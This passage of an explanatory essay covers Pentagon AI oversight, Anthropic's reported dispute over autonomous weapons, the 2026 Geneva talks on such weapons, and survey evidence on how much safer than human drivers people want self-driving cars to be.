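Two weeks after the announcement, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems operationally. Officials on four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after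 deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than rules. But the office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow this for fully autonomous weapons because the best AI models were not yet reliable enough. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might one day be important for national defence.

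The Pentagon blacklisted the company. By 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld that decision, according to a headline carried alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). NSPM-11 had meanwhile extended the government's position to other suppliers. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

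Amodei's warning is some evidence that the models were unreliable, because a company knows its own product well and normally has no reason to criticize it. But the warning is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. The court's ruling doesn't make the models any more or less reliable.

The outcome is awkward for Weld and Etzioni's claim. A supplier refused to provide an agent for a use it considered unsafe, which is a form of rejection, and the customer then rejected the supplier. The Pentagon's view could still be compatible with demanding safety if the Pentagon trusts its own tests more than a vendor's restrictions. Relying on those tests makes their quality, and the staff to run them, more important.

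### The Geneva conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. They received a set of elements for a possible agreement, which a group of government experts had already accepted by consensus.

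The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an "instrument". They must then recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The members did not agree to start negotiating a treaty, although more than 95 states supported one at the conference, by the count of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have long argued that existing humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, applies to these weapons.

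The objectors are isolated at the United Nations General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further consultations, with Russia among the three against. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee calling for states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could host treaty negotiations in which no single country has a veto. A treaty would still not restrict the main military powers' weapons if they refused to join it.

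The International Committee of the Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and that restrict all others. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a one-year treaty negotiation. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

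### Would a reliable weapon be acceptable?

The Red Cross proposal combines two objections that call for different answers. Its ban on unpredictable weapons is about reliability, and would no longer cover a weapon if engineers could show how it would behave in battle. The proposal would also ban weapons that target people, however well they worked.

One reason for the second ban is the view that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. Human Rights Watch and its partners argue that autonomous weapons undermine human dignity, because a machine cannot recognise the target as a person or take responsibility for the death. This objection does not depend on how often the machine is wrong, so no test result or proof can answer it. Better engineering could address only part of the concern about accountability. Better records could show which commander activated a weapon and what that commander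 knew, but they could not make the machine itself accountable.

The Patriot accidents support the first objection much more than the second. The system was meant to intercept missiles, and the crews believed they were shooting at missiles. A ban on weapons that target people would probably not have covered Patriot. A requirement for human involvement would not have been enough either, since people took part in both decisions.

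Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that more precise machines might spare civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot need not fire in fear, anger or self-defence, and could risk waiting for a more certain identification of its target. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had been able to wait. If this is right, a ban could lead to the deaths of people it is meant to protect, and those who object on grounds of dignity have to explain why they would accept those deaths. They can answer that the law already forbids some acts in war even when those acts would save lives.

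The reply also depends on reliability, which is hard to establish against an adapting enemy. Even a more precise weapon may not reduce the total harm. Suppose that 4 in every 100 strikes ordered by people kill a civilian, compared with 1 in 100 for a machine. In 1,000 strikes, the machine would reduce the number that kill a civilian from 40 to 10. But if the machine were cheap enough for an army to carry out 5,000 strikes instead, 50 would kill a civilian.

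## Surveys and experiments on how safe people want machines to be

Although civilians have little say over which weapons an army uses, they can refuse to ride in robotaxis. When researchers asked thousands of people how safe a driverless car would have to be before they accepted it, most wanted it to be much safer than an average human driver.

### Four to five times as safe

The most precise estimate of how safe people want self-driving cars to be comes from surveys in China and South Korea. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) introduced a way to measure acceptable risk without asking people how many times safer a car should be, and used it to survey 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans.

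One group of participants rated a series of risks from human driving, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and the other rated the same risks from self-driving cars. For each group, the researchers plotted how acceptance fell as the risk grew, then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. In South Korea, half of the first group accepted 10 deaths a year per million people and half of the second accepted only 2.2, so self-driving cars had to be about 4.5 times as safe (10 / 2.2). Averaged over several levels of acceptance, they had to be 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China for deaths, and 4.0 and 2.4 times as safe for injuries.

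Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe. They already meet this standard for injuries, but their record is still too short to show whether they meet it for deaths.

The participants' answers are a poor guide to the risks they tolerate in practice. Traffic accidents in South Korea killed about 85 people per million a year, more than eight times the rate that half the participants called acceptable for human drivers. In China the actual risk was about 90 times the acceptable level. People in both countries kept travelling by car. The ratio between the risks people accept from human and machine drivers is more reliable than the absolute figures, but only if people understate their tolerance for both by the same factor.

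Liu and colleagues also tested the ratio more directly. They asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 if a person was driving and 4.6 if the taxi drove itself. Another 120 young South Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe. Their willingness averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the 6.1 for the human driver, but the safer taxi still frightened people more than the human driver did. Nobody rated a taxi that was twice as safe, so the experiment can't show that people need a factor of five.

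### Drivers who think they are better than average

Americans demand similarly high levels of safety. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 of them how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that avoided 10% of accidents.

One possible reason is that people compare the car with themselves. The typical respondent believed 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer. That is reasonable if they rate themselves accurately, because a very safe driver would be at greater risk in a car only slightly safer than the average driver.

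Most drivers can be safer than average if a few bad ones cause most of the accidents. Suppose 10% of drivers cause 60% of accidents. The other 90% cause the remaining 40%, so their accident rate is 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, of the average. If everyone drove like them, accidents would fall by 56%. The second study avoided this complication by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many of these people must have been wrong.

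If inflated self-ratings cause the high demands, correcting the ratings should lower the demands. In a third study, of 1,925 people recruited online, half first read that most people overrate themselves. Their average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became more willing to accept less skilled human drivers. But the safety they demanded from a self-driving car did not fall measurably. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

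Self-ratings therefore can't be the whole explanation. Shariff and colleagues also point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a program even when it performs as well as a person or better, but this term describes the behaviour more than it explains it. Liu and colleagues looked for the feelings behind this aversion. In their comparison of equally safe taxis, fear accounted for about 1.2 points of the 1.5-point gap in willingness to ride, and lower trust for about 0.4. These figures are correlational because the researchers measured both feelings but did not change either one separately.

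### The Uber crash and who gets the blame

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver at the wheel was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

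Experiments on blame suggest that this outcome was not unusual. Awad and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. Robotaxis have no driver to share the blame, so the result may not apply to them.

Results differ when people compare crashes instead of dividing the blame for one. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier study found that people judge a crash involving a self-driving car as more severe and less acceptable than an equivalent crash involving an ordinary car. These harsher judgements do not necessarily mean that people blame the machine more, but they could still matter to a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars.

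People may also react more strongly when something that was supposed to protect them causes the harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of doing harm itself, even though the second fails or does harm about half as often. If driverless cars provoke the same reaction, a company that advertises their safety could worsen the response to its first fatal crash.

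### Fear after the crash

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, surveyed drivers a few weeks after Herzberg's death. According to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), 73% said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017. The increase was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

The rise was partly a return to an earlier level, since the figure had been 78% in early 2017 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). The survey can't isolate the effect of the Uber crash, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after it. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, but news about it may affect opinion of driverless cars too.

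| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* reports that AAA's figures are comparable only from 2021 onwards because AAA changed its method. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports a jump in fear from 55% to 68%. That jump was larger than the one after the Uber crash, and it came before Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. AAA's Greg Brannon linked the loss of trust to crashes in which people had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. If he is right, a careful robotaxi company can lose public trust because of another company's driver-assistance system.

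Fear of self-driving cars had eased somewhat by 2025, though much of the change could be chance. In a survey of 888 people, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, 61% were afraid of the cars, 26% were unsure and 13% trusted them, up from 9% a year earlier (Kothari (2025), in *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis*).

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is based on about 2,000 responses a year. Over the period, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars but more comfortable with automated trains. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully automated car would malfunction.

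The foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered in both 2019–20 and 2024–25. Of those who first preferred full automation, 57% later preferred less, while 49% of those who first preferred none later preferred some. People at either end of a scale can move in only one direction, so some of this shift towards the middle would occur even if people answered at random.

Waymo built most of its safety record during the same years, so a good record has evidently not been enough to reassure the country as a whole. But the survey was about cars that can drive anywhere at any time, which Waymo's cars can't do.

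### Why riders are more comfortable

Two large surveys in early 2026 found that few Americans had ridden in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March for *America meets the self-driving car*, and found that 7% had ridden in one and about a quarter would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone. The comfort figures are not directly comparable because the surveys used different scales. Americans are not unusually nervous. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

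In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may build trust, but the same figures could arise if it never changed anyone's mind.

Pew's figures could arise without a ride changing anyone's opinion, simply because comfortable people were more likely to ride. In a group of 1,000 adults, 70 might be very comfortable with driverless cars before anyone has ridden in one. If 20 of those 70 and 30 of the other 930 then take a ride, and nobody's opinion changes, 20 of the 50 riders (40%) are very comfortable, compared with 50 of the 950 people who have not ridden (about 5%).

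Batur and Pendyala found that riders differ from other people. Among adults with a graduate degree, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. People with graduate degrees were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable as those with a high school education or less. Living in a city with a robotaxi service could also affect both whether people ride and whether they feel comfortable.

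A more direct way to learn whether riding changes people's views is to ask riders. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders in a survey by the car-industry company Cox Automotive said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved. But people may misremember what they used to think, and those who expected to hate the ride probably never took one. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of Cox's respondents said they had used a robotaxi. That is more than three times Pew's figure from eight months earlier, so Cox's sample may have included an unusually large share of people interested in the technology.

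A better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and then compare the two halves. It would still measure the effect only on people willing to volunteer.

Familiarity can also make people more selective. In a 2026 poll for the campaign group SAVE-US, 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, against 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*). Yet Austin also had the most opposition to Tesla's robotaxi service, which 73% thought should not operate. People there may be judging each company separately, though SAVE-US, which paid for the poll, wants stricter rules.

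### Fear and paid rides

Waymo's ridership grew during the same period in which most drivers told AAA that they were afraid of self-driving cars. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported in April 2025 that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, five times as many as a year earlier.

A driverless taxi service can grow rapidly while most people remain wary of it, because it needs only a minority of them as riders. In a metropolitan area with 4 million adults, the 7% who are very comfortable would be 280,000 people. If each took one ride a week, they would take more rides per week than Waymo was providing across all its cities in April 2025. Rapid growth shows that enough people accept the cars to support a business, but not that most people have changed their minds.

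Some people who say in surveys that they are afraid of driverless cars would probably ride in one if it were cheaper or arrived sooner. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that what people do may differ substantially from what they say about a hypothetical car. For example, the South Koreans and Chinese who called ordinary traffic unacceptably dangerous presumably still travel in it.

People who refuse to ride in self-driving cars still have to share the street with them. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents felt comfortable walking or cycling near one. Pedestrians cannot act on this discomfort by choosing another taxi, so they have to turn to officials, who can restrict a service that its passengers like, as California did with Waymo's freeway rides.

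### Would proof or certification help?

Weld and Etzioni's claim is about the evidence for safety as well as safety itself. Liu and colleagues and Shariff and colleagues tested how much safety people demand, but they told participants how safe a car was instead of showing them a mathematical proof, a certificate or a real crash record. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a proof would persuade people more than a good operating record.

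The South Korean taxi experiment comes closest to testing the effect of published safety data. People who read that the taxi was five times as safe as a human driver gave it an average trust score of 6.0, compared with 5.1 among those who read that it was only as safe as a human driver. This suggests that a better safety figure raises trust. But the two groups took part in separate studies, their average ages differed by three years, and the safety figure came from researchers rather than a company trying to sell rides.

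Doubt about such figures could explain part of the demand for extra safety. Suppose a company says that its car has 80% fewer crashes than a human driver. A passenger thinks there is a 75% chance that this is true, and a 25% chance that the car is really 3.4 times as dangerous as a human. The expected risk, relative to a human driver, is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1

For this passenger, a car said to be five times as safe as a human driver is no better than one. Making the car safer would barely help, since even a claim of zero crashes would reduce the total only to 0.85. An independent check that cut the passenger's doubt from 25% to 5% would reduce it to 0.36. On this account, credible evidence can increase acceptance more than another improvement to the car, as Weld and Etzioni would expect. The experiments don't test this explanation but are consistent with it, because participants trusted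 the self-driving taxi less even when they read that it was equally safe.

Polls suggest that many people would be satisfied with a government safety check. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. A "vision test" for the cars had 76% support. The group campaigns for such rules, and a real standard may reassure people less than they expect. Still, minimum requirements are far weaker than a proof, so the poll is some evidence against the premise that only strong guarantees are credible.

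In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 74% of respondents wanted to be able to take over from the car if something went wrong. Robotaxi passengers can't do this, and might make matters worse if they could.

General trust in AI also seems to matter to how people judge AI drivers. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed a Pew survey of 5,255 adults and found that people's views of AI drivers compared with human ones were more closely related to their trust in AI than to their level of concern about it. Dissatisfaction with human drivers may make little difference. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, found in the same survey that people who worried more about local driving rated AI drivers slightly higher but were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled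 out.

Evidence of safety would not resolve every objection to driverless cars. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,631 adults in which about 85% expected the cars to eliminate jobs. People with more education or income were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and greater inequality, so they could want to use the cars and still vote to restrict them.

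### The cost of waiting

High demands for safety may lead to more deaths if they keep useful cars off the road. Kalra and Groves argued this in a 2017 RAND report, which Shariff and colleagues summarise. The report compared policies that would admit driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Over 30 years, admitting them once they were 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting for near-perfect cars. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and they would improve faster by gaining experience on real roads.

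The scenario below uses invented figures. Human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, close to the current US toll. Under the early policy, the cars start out 10% safer and average 30% safer over the first decade. Under the late policy, they arrive ten years later and are 90% safer from the start. In each row, the lives saved are 40,000 × the cars' share of driving × the reduction in deaths per mile × 10 years.

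| Years | Early: share of driving and reduction in deaths | Lives saved | Late: share of driving and reduction in deaths | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10% and 30% | 12,000 | None | 0 |
| 11–20 | 40% and 80% | 128,000 | 10% and 90% | 36,000 |
| 21–30 | 70% and 90% | 252,000 | 40% and 90% | 144,000 |
| Total | | 392,000 | | 180,000 |

In this scenario, waiting leads to 212,000 more deaths. The early policy saves only 12,000 lives in the first decade, when the cars are not much safer than human drivers. Most of its advantage comes later, because by the time the late cars arrive, the early ones have improved and more people use them.

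Introducing self-driving cars early does little good if people refuse to use them. Shariff and colleagues warn that early crashes could make people reluctant to use the cars, and that this reluctance would be very hard to overcome. Liu and colleagues also think that allowing slightly safer cars could backfire, though they concede that requiring cars to be four to five times as safe could also lead to many deaths. Neither group tested whether early crashes delay adoption.

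In the scenario above, waiting would save more lives only if a backlash cut the use of the early cars by more than 54% in every decade. After the Uber crash, the share of drivers who did not say they were too afraid fell by only about a quarter, from 37% to 27%. If use fell by the same proportion for all 30 years, the early policy would still save about 286,000 lives. However, stated fear is only a rough guide to use, and a long national ban could do far more damage than a change in opinion.

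The aftermath of the Uber crash also offers little evidence of a long delay. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company later sold its self-driving division. But in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg's death, Waymo began charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Officials and customers rejected one company without rejecting the technology. This single case can't show how much faster robotaxis might have spread without the crash.

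Waiting for safer cars would not prevent visible failures either. If self-driving cars that were 90% safer than human drivers did all the driving in the United States, they would still kill about 4,000 people a year, or 11 a day.

A more serious problem for RAND's argument is that nobody can tell in advance when a car has become 10% safer than human drivers, as Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates imply. A regulator who tried to admit cars at that point could easily admit some that were more dangerous than human drivers, and would find out only after they had been on the road for years.
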